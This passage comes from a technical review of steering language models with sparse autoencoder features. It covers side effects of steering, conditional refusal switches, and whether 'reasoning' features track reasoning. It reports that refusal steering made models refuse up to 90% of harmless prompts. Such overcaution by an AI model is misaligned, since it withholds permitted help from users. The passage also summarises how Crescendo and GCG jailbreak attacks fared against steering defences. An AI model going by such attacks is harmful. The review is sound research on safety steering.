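The two tests also used different concepts. Wu and colleagues chose features at random and tried to steer towards the concepts in their labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's topics than on Wu and colleagues' concepts, which suggests that the topics were easier. So SAE features can steer well towards some common topics, but the average feature with an automatic label steers badly.

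Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see its main use in research, as a way to test whether a feature's label is right. They also found that the judge gave several answers zero points for matching the target topic even though they did match it.

### Choosing a direction by its effects

If a feature's own direction often has the wrong effect, one can look for another direction that has the right one. Chalnev and colleagues do this by using the SAE only to read. They steer Gemma 2 2B with some direction, let it write 896 short texts, and run those texts through the model again without steering. The effect of the direction is the change in each feature's average value:

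y = average feature values on steered text − average on unsteered text

They measured y for 50,000 directions and fitted a linear rule that predicts it from the direction x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of M, written M_j, is the direction that raises feature j fastest according to this rule. The vector b holds changes that the rule predicts whatever the direction, such as increases in very common features. To raise feature j with few side effects, they steer along

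s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The second term points away from directions that would add to those general changes.

The method was tested on nine topics with the opening "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was. The final score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two ratings.

| Direction | London | Wedding | Praise | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
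| SAE decoder direction | 0.006 | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.129 |
| Difference in means | 0.048 | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.217 |
| Chosen by its effects | 0.538 | 0.543 | 0.284 | 0.360 |

The new directions had the best score on seven topics. The SAE had a feature for London, but its ordinary decoder direction never made the model mention London, even at high strength. A different direction for the same feature made the model write about London.

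These scores somewhat overstate how well all three methods work, because each is the best value over many steering strengths on the same texts. The test also covers only nine topics, short passages and base models that haven't learned to follow instructions. The method can only steer toward concepts that the SAE already has a feature for. Still, the method offers a practical way to handle the split between reading and writing, by using the feature to define the target and finding the steering direction separately.

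### What steering breaks

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured the side effects of making a model refuse more. They had Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse one request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped each of the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal, one at a time, and kept the two that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts. The table gives results for these two features, 22373 and 20528. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

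| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| 20528 clamped to 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both clamped to 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |

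Steering unsurprisingly made the model refuse more safe prompts. The loss of general ability is odder, because the steered model refused none of the exam or mathematics questions. Its scores fell because it gave wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Running the model through the SAE without steering left MMLU at 66.5% and GSM8K at 85.7%, so reconstruction error did not cause the loss.

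Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy lowered benchmark scores at least as much as amplifying the refusal feature did, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues note that an Anthropic team that steered features related to social bias reached a similar conclusion in 2024, finding that steering can produce the desired behaviour but can also lower general performance.

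On Llama 3.1 8B, a small increase in steering strength ruined the model's arithmetic. Clamping one refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. Raising the clamp to 3.0 increased refusals by another two points and cut GSM8K accuracy to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 59% to 53% over the same increase, so someone who checked only MMLU would have missed the collapse in arithmetic.

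It is still unclear why a refusal feature affects arithmetic. Clamping pushes every token towards refusal, including tokens on which the feature would normally be inactive, and the push overlaps with other directions the model is using. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid pushing tokens on which the feature is inactive by multiplying its existing value instead of fixing it. A factor of 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and left general ability intact, but MMLU scores fell sharply once the factor passed 500. The feature apparently has small values on ordinary exam questions too, which a large enough factor turns into large pushes.

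A system prompt worked slightly better than steering against Crescendo attacks, in which another language model leads the target towards a harmful answer over up to ten turns. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time with neither defence, 33% with feature 22373 clamped to 12, and 29% with the system prompt, which barely reduced the model's general ability. On single prompts, steering worked much better than the system prompt, which raised refusals by only 11 points.

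### Several features at once

Steering two features adds both directions, and any overlap between them strengthens both pushes. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and cosine ρ, then adding α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ moves the activation along d₁ by

α₁ + α₂ρ

If two features are each steered with strength 10 and their directions have cosine similarity ρ = 0.3, the activation moves 13 along each direction instead of 10. A strength that is safe for each feature alone may therefore be too high when both are steered together.

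Training does little to prevent overlap between features that rarely occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) expresses the interference between two features in the decoder as

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) · E[z_i z_j]

which is the overlap of their directions times the average product of their values. If two features are never active together, the second factor is zero and the SAE pays nothing for the overlap. Someone who steers with both then creates the very combination that training had no reason to handle.

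O'Brien and colleagues' results for the two refusal features are consistent with this. Compared with clamping feature 22373 alone, clamping both to 12 improved the score on unsafe prompts by less than three points, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 36% to 8% and MMLU accuracy fell to about chance level. But the total steering strength was also larger, so the result doesn't separate the effect of interference from that of stronger steering.

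At low strengths, the same pair of features worked well against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Clamping both features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13%, while GSM8K stayed at 84% and MMLU fell by three points. But GCG searched for these strings on the unsteered model, and an attacker who ran it on the steered model might find strings that work. Neither feature was tested alone, so we don't know whether both were needed.

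To control for the size of the push, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared suppressing one group of three features together with suppressing five unrelated groups of three whose combined push was nearly the same size. The model left placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the first group and in none of 360 with the others, so the effect depended on which features they combined. The share of broken text also ranged from 8% to 54% across the unrelated groups, so the size of a push is a poor predictor of how much damage it will do.

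Steering sometimes requires several features because the SAE has split one concept between them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and adding them can improve the selection.

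Another approach starts from a difference in means and uses SAE features to correct it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) combines three vectors:

v′ = α₁·v_steer − α₂·v_noise + α₃·v_useful

Here v_steer is the difference in means, v_noise combines features whose labels are unrelated to the goal, and v_useful combines features whose labels match it. If every positive example were a formal letter, v_steer would also push the output towards formality, and subtracting the feature for formal style would help. The method uses labels to decide which features to add, but a label describes what a feature detects, which may differ from how it changes the output.

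### Steering only when a condition holds

Most of the damage to ordinary questions comes from steering when there is no need to. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch. Their method uses no SAE. It finds one direction v that causes refusal and another direction c that indicates a type of prompt, both from contrasting examples. The rule is

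h′ = h + f·α·v

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, they project the activation onto c and take the cosine between the activation and its projection. The result is |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), so it measures how closely the activation lines up with c in either direction. (In practice they also squash the projection slightly.) A search over training examples picks the layer, the threshold and whether the switch should turn on above or below it. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, it turned on refusal when the value at layer 7 was below 0.048.

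| Refusal rate, before → after | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which learned to refuse through ordinary safety training, refused 76% of the same harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. However, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions and didn't include the kind of question that models refuse by mistake, such as how to kill a Python process.

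O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with an SAE feature, steering only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 28 points, compared with 38 under constant steering, but this approach avoided much of the damage to other tasks. The ten-point difference came from unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. The same classifier model also judged whether the answers were refusals, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. And if a classifier has already flagged a prompt, the developer could return a standard refusal without steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

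Detecting when to steer and steering the model don't have to use the same direction, or even the same method. For example, a linear probe could detect when to steer, and a direction chosen for its effect on the output could then be used to steer.

#### OR, NOT and AND

Lee and colleagues also combine conditions. With OR, the model refuses if a prompt matches any of several types, such as hate speech or requests for legal opinions. With NOT, they reverse the comparison, so that a health assistant refuses everything that isn't about health. The NOT condition also blocked types of prompt absent from the training examples, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted topic was clearly different from the rest. In a test, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did.

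The main experiments don't include AND, but it could easily be written as the product of two switches, f = f₁·f₂. Combining conditions also combines their errors. Assume the errors are independent. If five switches each turn on by mistake for 2% of harmless prompts, an OR of all five turns on for 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of those prompts. If two detectors each catch 90% of their cases, an AND of the two catches about 81%. A full rule engine that applies many such conditions in sequence would need much more accurate detectors than a single switch does.

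Rules can also conflict in how they change the model's activations. Lee and colleagues tried to suppress refusal for some topics and induce it for others in the same model, and found that the induced refusals often became weaker. If a prompt partly matches both conditions, one rule can add α·v while the other subtracts it, so the two changes cancel even though each rule works as intended alone.

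## Whether "reasoning" features track reasoning

A rule such as "if the model is backtracking, check the previous step" needs a feature that detects backtracking itself. Several teams have reported features for reasoning, mostly in models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. But the usual way of finding these features can't distinguish reasoning from the words people use when they reason.

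### How researchers choose reasoning features

Contrastive selection looks for reasoning features by comparing a feature's values on texts that spell out their reasoning steps with its values on texts that don't. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, ran two small Pythia models on school mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought. Swapping features from the chain-of-thought runs into the other runs raised the log-probability of the answer. Other teams start from vocabulary. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, look for features that are selectively active on reasoning-related words, and *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts with features that make strategy keywords more likely.

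Chains of thought are full of marker words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore", so a feature that detected only the word "wait" would separate them well from other text. It would be just as active on "please wait outside". Steering with it would make the model write "wait" more often, which could look like more careful reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. They studied 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, using six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each configuration they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing, and cut every text to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest value in each text and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

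d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 9 on reasoning texts and 5 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, d is 1. The top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, so they separated the two kinds of text.

The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both. In the Gemma 3 models, the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features, so much of each list probably reflects the subject or style of one dataset.

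### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on text that contains typical phrases such as "therefore" but no reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

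Contrastive selection tests only the first criterion. The other two are strict. A feature that responds both to the word "wait" and to an actual change of plan fails the second, although it could still be useful. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such mixed features. Reasoning also covers many activities, so a feature for one of them, such as checking arithmetic, should be inactive on most reasoning text.

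### Why a sparsity penalty may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that every reasoning text shares, and g is everything that varies from one text to another, such as phrasing and the order of steps. g is random and spread evenly over n further directions, all at right angles, and its expected squared length is 1.

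They then give the SAE an ideal dictionary with one feature for each of these directions, so no information is lost to missing features. The SAE picks the values z that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. Because the directions are orthogonal, each value can be calculated separately. The penalty shrinks every component of h by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

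The cue loses λ/2 once. The varying part loses it in every direction, and the more directions it is spread over, the smaller each component is to begin with. The theorem bounds the expected squared length that survives in the varying part:

E‖z_varying‖² ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

where φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π), the height of the standard bell curve at u. Let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that every component shrinks by 0.1. The cue falls from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length, however large n is. The varying part does much worse:

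| Varying directions n | Typical size of a component | u | Bound on the share retained | Exact expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column uses the exact expression from the proof, before Ma and colleagues simplify it into the bound.

They prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps K components, it retains in expectation at most a share (K/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2) of the varying part. With K = 10 and n = 900, this bound is 19%.

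This differs from absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Here the varying part disappears because it is spread too thinly to justify the sparsity penalty for encoding it.

However, the model relies on a strong assumption. It has g average to zero in every direction, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts have in common. If a language model had a direction for backtracking that was active whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue and would survive the penalty just as well. So the theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no fixed direction, but it doesn't show whether reasoning has one. Ma and colleagues also leave out how real SAEs learn their dictionaries, and they present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

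### Inserting the trigger words

The first experiment tests the second criterion. For each of the top 100 features, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts from the Pile. Four of their eight insertion methods put three single tokens into a 64-token text, for example at the start, scattered throughout, or in place of other words. The other four used pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens from the reasoning texts.

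They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by the insertion method that had the largest effect on it. The table gives some of the results as counts out of 100 features.

| Model, layer and reasoning texts | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17, mathematics | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
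| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the 14 main configurations, inserted tokens triggered between 45% and 90% of the features, including those with only small effects. In the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43% to 96%.

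"Triggered" overstates the small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text activates the feature more strongly than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a d of 0.8. If only large effects count, the share of features triggered ranges from 23% to 66% in the main configurations and stays below 10% in the Gemma 2 models. Choosing the best of eight methods also makes finding an effect more likely, but with 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 would rarely arise by chance.

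Ma and colleagues also report activation values for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22. The mean rose from 417 on unaltered texts to 550 on altered ones, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The inserted words apparently produced some very high values without reproducing the typical response to reasoning.

The comparison group is a weakness because Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with untouched ones rather than with texts containing three random words. Any stray words at the start of a passage might raise the activation of some features, and putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one configuration they analysed.

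The inserted words may also mislead the language model itself, and the feature may correctly reflect this. A person who reads "Wait, let me" in the middle of a news report will expect a change of mind. If the model predicts one too, a real backtracking feature should become active. When Li and colleagues attacked SAE features, they used linear probes to check whether the model's own representation had changed. A similar check would have helped here.

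### Looking for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran another test on features that barely responded to inserted words, using up to 20 per configuration. They gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activate the feature, and asked it to hypothesize what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had activated the feature.

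The thresholds were fractions of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of that maximum, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of it. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then produced a verdict on the feature.

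Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and its confidence was high for 236 of them. None of the 126 features tested in the other configurations passed either.

Some of the examples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B was active on the opening "First, I need to", about equally whether the writer went on to solve a subtraction problem about stamps or to wipe a table. It was inactive on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without that opening. Feature 6048 was active on the word "I" when a writer announced a plan.

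#### How much the counterexamples prove

Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and gave the final verdicts, so the results depend heavily on what it classifies as reasoning. Some of its "non-reasoning" texts look like reasoning to me. In one written for feature 14872, someone wants to check whether their car tyres are properly inflated, looks for the recommended pressure and tries to work out which tyre is low. That is a plan for solving a practical problem, and a planning feature should activate on it.

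Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault. In the original texts for feature 491, a writer plans how to answer a question. One of the paraphrases states only that context helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. This keeps the subject but drops the planning, so a feature that tracks planning should not activate on it.

The search also looks for failures without measuring how common they are. A feature that stayed above the limit on 90% of paraphrases would still fail on at least three of fifty random paraphrases about 89% of the time. The actual failure rates seem to have been much higher than 10%. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and for 115 of these the search ended within two rounds. Each of those 115 features therefore failed on at least three of no more than ten paraphrases.

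The experiment's most important gap is that Ma and colleagues didn't run the test on features whose meaning nobody doubts, such as one for baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge. Many ordinary features also switch off under paraphrase, so some of them might fail the test too. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the result is specific to reasoning.

The short texts may also have affected which features were selected. Sixty-four tokens is about 50 words, rarely enough for a writer to try an approach, see it fail and choose another. Truncation probably also keeps many of the openings, where writers announce what they are about to do. That would help explain why so many of the features detect phrases like "Let's break down" and "We are given". A feature that needs several hundred words of context would have had little chance of being selected.

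Even if the result is correct, it applies only to single features. A model could represent reasoning across many features, or in a way that no single direction captures, and Ma and colleagues say they haven't ruled this out.

### The steering check

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

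| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports "minimal changes" in its abstract, and its lay summary on the conference page says that changing such features has little effect on benchmark performance. Neither description fits the table, where changing two of the three features cut the GPQA score by about half or more, though the body of the paper does mention "degradations". The AIME figures are less informative, because the fall from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two problems.

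The large drops don't show that features 1053 and 0 are involved in reasoning either. Both steered scores are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. A model that reasoned badly should still do about as well as guessing, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The steering was very strong, at twice the feature's highest activation on any reasoning text. O'Brien and colleagues had found that amplifying a philosophy feature also ruins benchmark scores. The check didn't include weaker steering or unrelated features for comparison, so it can't separate a specific effect from general damage.

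Ma and colleagues call the experiment supplementary and don't regard steering as a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning. I agree, and would give the table very little weight either way.

### Detecting reasoning without the cue words

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), suspected that SAEs learn so many word-level features because they have to rebuild each token's activation separately. Their alternative, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and trains the SAE to rebuild the average.

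They tested it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each kind, they used labelled passages to pick the best single feature and set its cutoff so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The passages were 280 to 420 words, long enough to describe a plan failing and being revised.

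DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, then rewrote 100 unused passages of each kind in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and the other did the reverse. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

The result for the token-level SAEs supports Ma and colleagues, since it comes from a different model, longer texts and a more direct test. The 66% result also shows something they couldn't, which is that a single feature can sometimes recognise backtracking in new wording. The language model's activations must therefore carry information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the usual words. For backtracking, at least, the low score of the token-level features seems to come from those SAEs, not the language model.

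However, the comparison favours the new method. The rewrites without cue words left out the words that most activated the token-level features, and the rewrites without reasoning kept those words. Wang and colleagues did not make equivalent rewrites using the words that most activate the Mean-Chunk features. They defend this as a realistic test for finding reasoning that lacks obvious cues, which is fair, but a test targeting the Mean-Chunk features' weak points might produce a smaller gap.

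The results also depend on how passages are scored. Wang and colleagues normally scored a passage by the feature's highest value on any token. When they first averaged one token-level SAE's values over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoff, the SAE rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages that had backtracking words but no backtracking, but it detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

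Their summary score for all five kinds of reasoning is weaker than the backtracking result. It averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of a related chunk-level SAE, which also learns to predict the neighbouring passage, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never activates would score 50%, because it would miss every real case and reject every false one. The chunk-level features do better, but not by enough to serve as reliable conditions in a rule.

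### Whether cue features play a part in reasoning

A feature can fail Ma and colleagues' criteria and still help the model reason. For example, writing "wait" may prompt a model to check its last step, and the feature behind the word would then help the model correct itself. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording during generation raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that features associated with reasoning can change a model's written steps or strategy, even though tests with cue words and paraphrases can cast doubt on those features' labels.

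Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, offer some evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long chains of thought. They suppressed the three features whose total activation was highest while the model was thinking. One of them, 4416, is active on phrases such as "Let's see" and on remarks that an approach isn't working. The table shows the change in phrases like "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 tokens, the change in output length, and how often the model still put its final answer in the required box.

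| Feature suppressed | Phrases like "wait" | Output length | Final answer boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | +107% | 0% |

Suppressing feature 4416 reduced the number of phrases like "wait", as its label would suggest. Suppressing feature 28634 greatly increased them, but the text became repetitive and added little information. An increase in these phrases is therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning more.

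The experiment by Cheng and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that reasoning depends on a fragile coordination among a few specialised features. They chose the most active features, which the model may need for writing any long text. They suppressed no other features for comparison, and they measured wording, format and length but not whether the answers were correct. A better test would suppress one of the cue features that Ma and colleagues identified, then compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from suppressing an unrelated feature that is just as active.

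## Steering how a model reasons

Amplifying a feature that only detects cue words might still change how a model solves problems. It could change the model's style, for example by producing longer answers or more sentences that begin with "wait". It could also change the model's strategy, for example by making it check a result with a second method. Controllable logical reasoning would require more than either change, because the model's conclusions would have to follow more reliably from its premises.

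Many of the experiments use small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that DeepSeek trained them on R1's long chains of thought.

### Choosing features by reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems. They listed the words that R1 used much more often, dropped those that are also common in ordinary books, and picked ten by hand that signal reasoning. They then ranked features by a measure they call ReasonScore:

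ReasonScore = s · H^0.7 − o

Here s is the feature's share of all feature activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after, and o is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it is active around only one of them to 1 if it is equally active around all ten. A feature that responds equally to only two of the words has H = log 2 / log 10 = 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43% of its size. Weighting by H keeps out features that respond only to "wait", but a feature for hesitant language in general would score very well. Ma and colleagues doubt that features chosen this way track reasoning at all.

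Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and kept 46 after inspecting them by hand. They steered the model by adding each feature's direction, scaled to twice its highest recorded activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by up to four points. The other 29 had little effect or lowered accuracy slightly.

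They then tested the nine best features, and feature 3942, which shortened answers, on three benchmarks, taking a majority vote over four answers per problem. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
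| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain came from feature 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. But its 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30, and 61104 was the best of ten features. The MATH-500 gains are also overstated, because the researchers chose the features by their accuracy on MATH-500. Their main experiments don't compare these results with steering a random feature at the same strength.

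Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the 46 features exist only in reasoning models. They trained an SAE on the base model Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text, then fine-tuned the SAE in stages, switching to the reasoning model and to reasoning text. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original SAE. Switching only the model still produced no matches, and switching only the text produced matches for 4% of the features. Switching both produced matches for 51% or 60%, depending on which was switched first. Most of these features therefore seem to depend on reasoning training, but a feature for R1's habit of writing "wait" would show the same pattern.

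### Choosing features by their effect on strategy

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* argues that a feature's strong activation is a poor guide to whether it can control the model's output, because a feature that detects a word doesn't necessarily make the model write it. The same is true of Arad and colleagues' input features.

The method, SAE-Steering, aims at five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking by another method, and trying out an assumption. Each has a short list of keywords, such as "another", "case" and "approach" for checking. The first stage uses the logit lens to find the tokens that each feature favours:

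L = W_decᵀ U

U is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. A feature is kept if at least two of the ten tokens it promotes most are keywords for a strategy and its effect on each of those keywords exceeds 0.1. This filter left 143 of 65,536 features for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

The second stage tests each remaining feature on 50 partly written answers to AIME problems. The model continues each answer for 512 tokens with and without steering, and GPT-4o judges whether the strategy occurs more often in the steered version. The researchers started the steering strength at 15 and lowered it until the text stopped repeating. Of the features left after the first stage, 61% for the Llama model and 52% for Qwen could control a strategy. When ReasonScore picked the same number of features, the figures were 33% and 27%.

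Three language models voted on whether steering had increased the use of the strategy in new answers. The table averages their verdicts over both steered models and all five strategies.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of the keywords directly | 41% | 49% |
| Insert a written instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
| Add a direction from labelled examples, without an SAE | 62% | 72% |
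| SAE-Steering | 76% | 87% |

SAE-Steering's advantage over the direction from labelled examples varies a lot by strategy. With the Llama model on AIME, SAE-Steering succeeded 76% of the time for checking, compared with 48% for the labelled direction. For backtracking the two were almost equal, at 69% and 67%. The model judges agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, so the counts are reasonably trustworthy. However, any disturbance changes what the model writes over 512 tokens and will sometimes add an instance of the strategy by accident. The comparison doesn't include a random direction to measure how often this happens, so it is unclear what score would mean no control.

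#### What a push at the last layer can do

The main experiments add the feature's direction f to the output of the model's last layer. After that, only a final normalisation and the matrix U remain. Leaving out the normalisation, which rescales the whole vector, the new token scores are

Uᵀ(h + αf) = Uᵀh + α·Uᵀf

The extra term is the same at every token, so this kind of steering adds a fixed bias toward some words over others. No later layer uses the changed activation, so beyond this bias, the rest of the answer can differ only because the model has already written different words.

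*Controllable LLM Reasoning* takes the gap between SAE-Steering and raising the keywords' scores as evidence that the features encode deeper concepts of strategy. A simpler reading, based on the equation, is that the feature supplies a longer and better-balanced list of words. In one example, raising the score of "another" made the model write "m=another value" and keep testing numbers, while the SAE feature made it write "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach".

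Steering can still change the strategy itself, because a model that has written "Alternatively" will usually go on to try an alternative. Steering also works at layers before the last one, where the change passes through more of the model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, control was about equally strong at the layers tested after layer 20. But the first stage had also chosen the features at those layers by their effect on keywords.

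#### Correcting wrong answers

The researchers tested whether changing the model's strategy helps it reach right answers. They collected wrong answers, added the word "wait" to the end of the reasoning, and steered what the model wrote next. A small trained network picked one of fifteen features for each answer. On MATH-500, the Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong answers with SAE-Steering, 22% with the direction from labelled examples, and 21% with "wait" alone.

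Across both models and three benchmarks, SAE-Steering corrected about 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than "wait" alone. The test contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure the effect on overall accuracy, although *Controllable LLM Reasoning* calls the result an accuracy improvement. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the steering would also be applied to right answers and could make some of them wrong.

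The GPQA results are especially weak evidence that a change of strategy can help. A model that abandons a wrong choice and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time, so randomly changing 36% of the wrong answers would match the 12% correction rate that both models reached. The MATH-500 result is better evidence because guessing rarely works there.

Subtracting a feature can also weaken the behavior it promotes. Subtracting the checking feature throughout the Llama model's answers to AIME 2024 reduced checks per answer from 13 to 9 and answer length from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one question.

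### SAEs trained on whole reasoning steps

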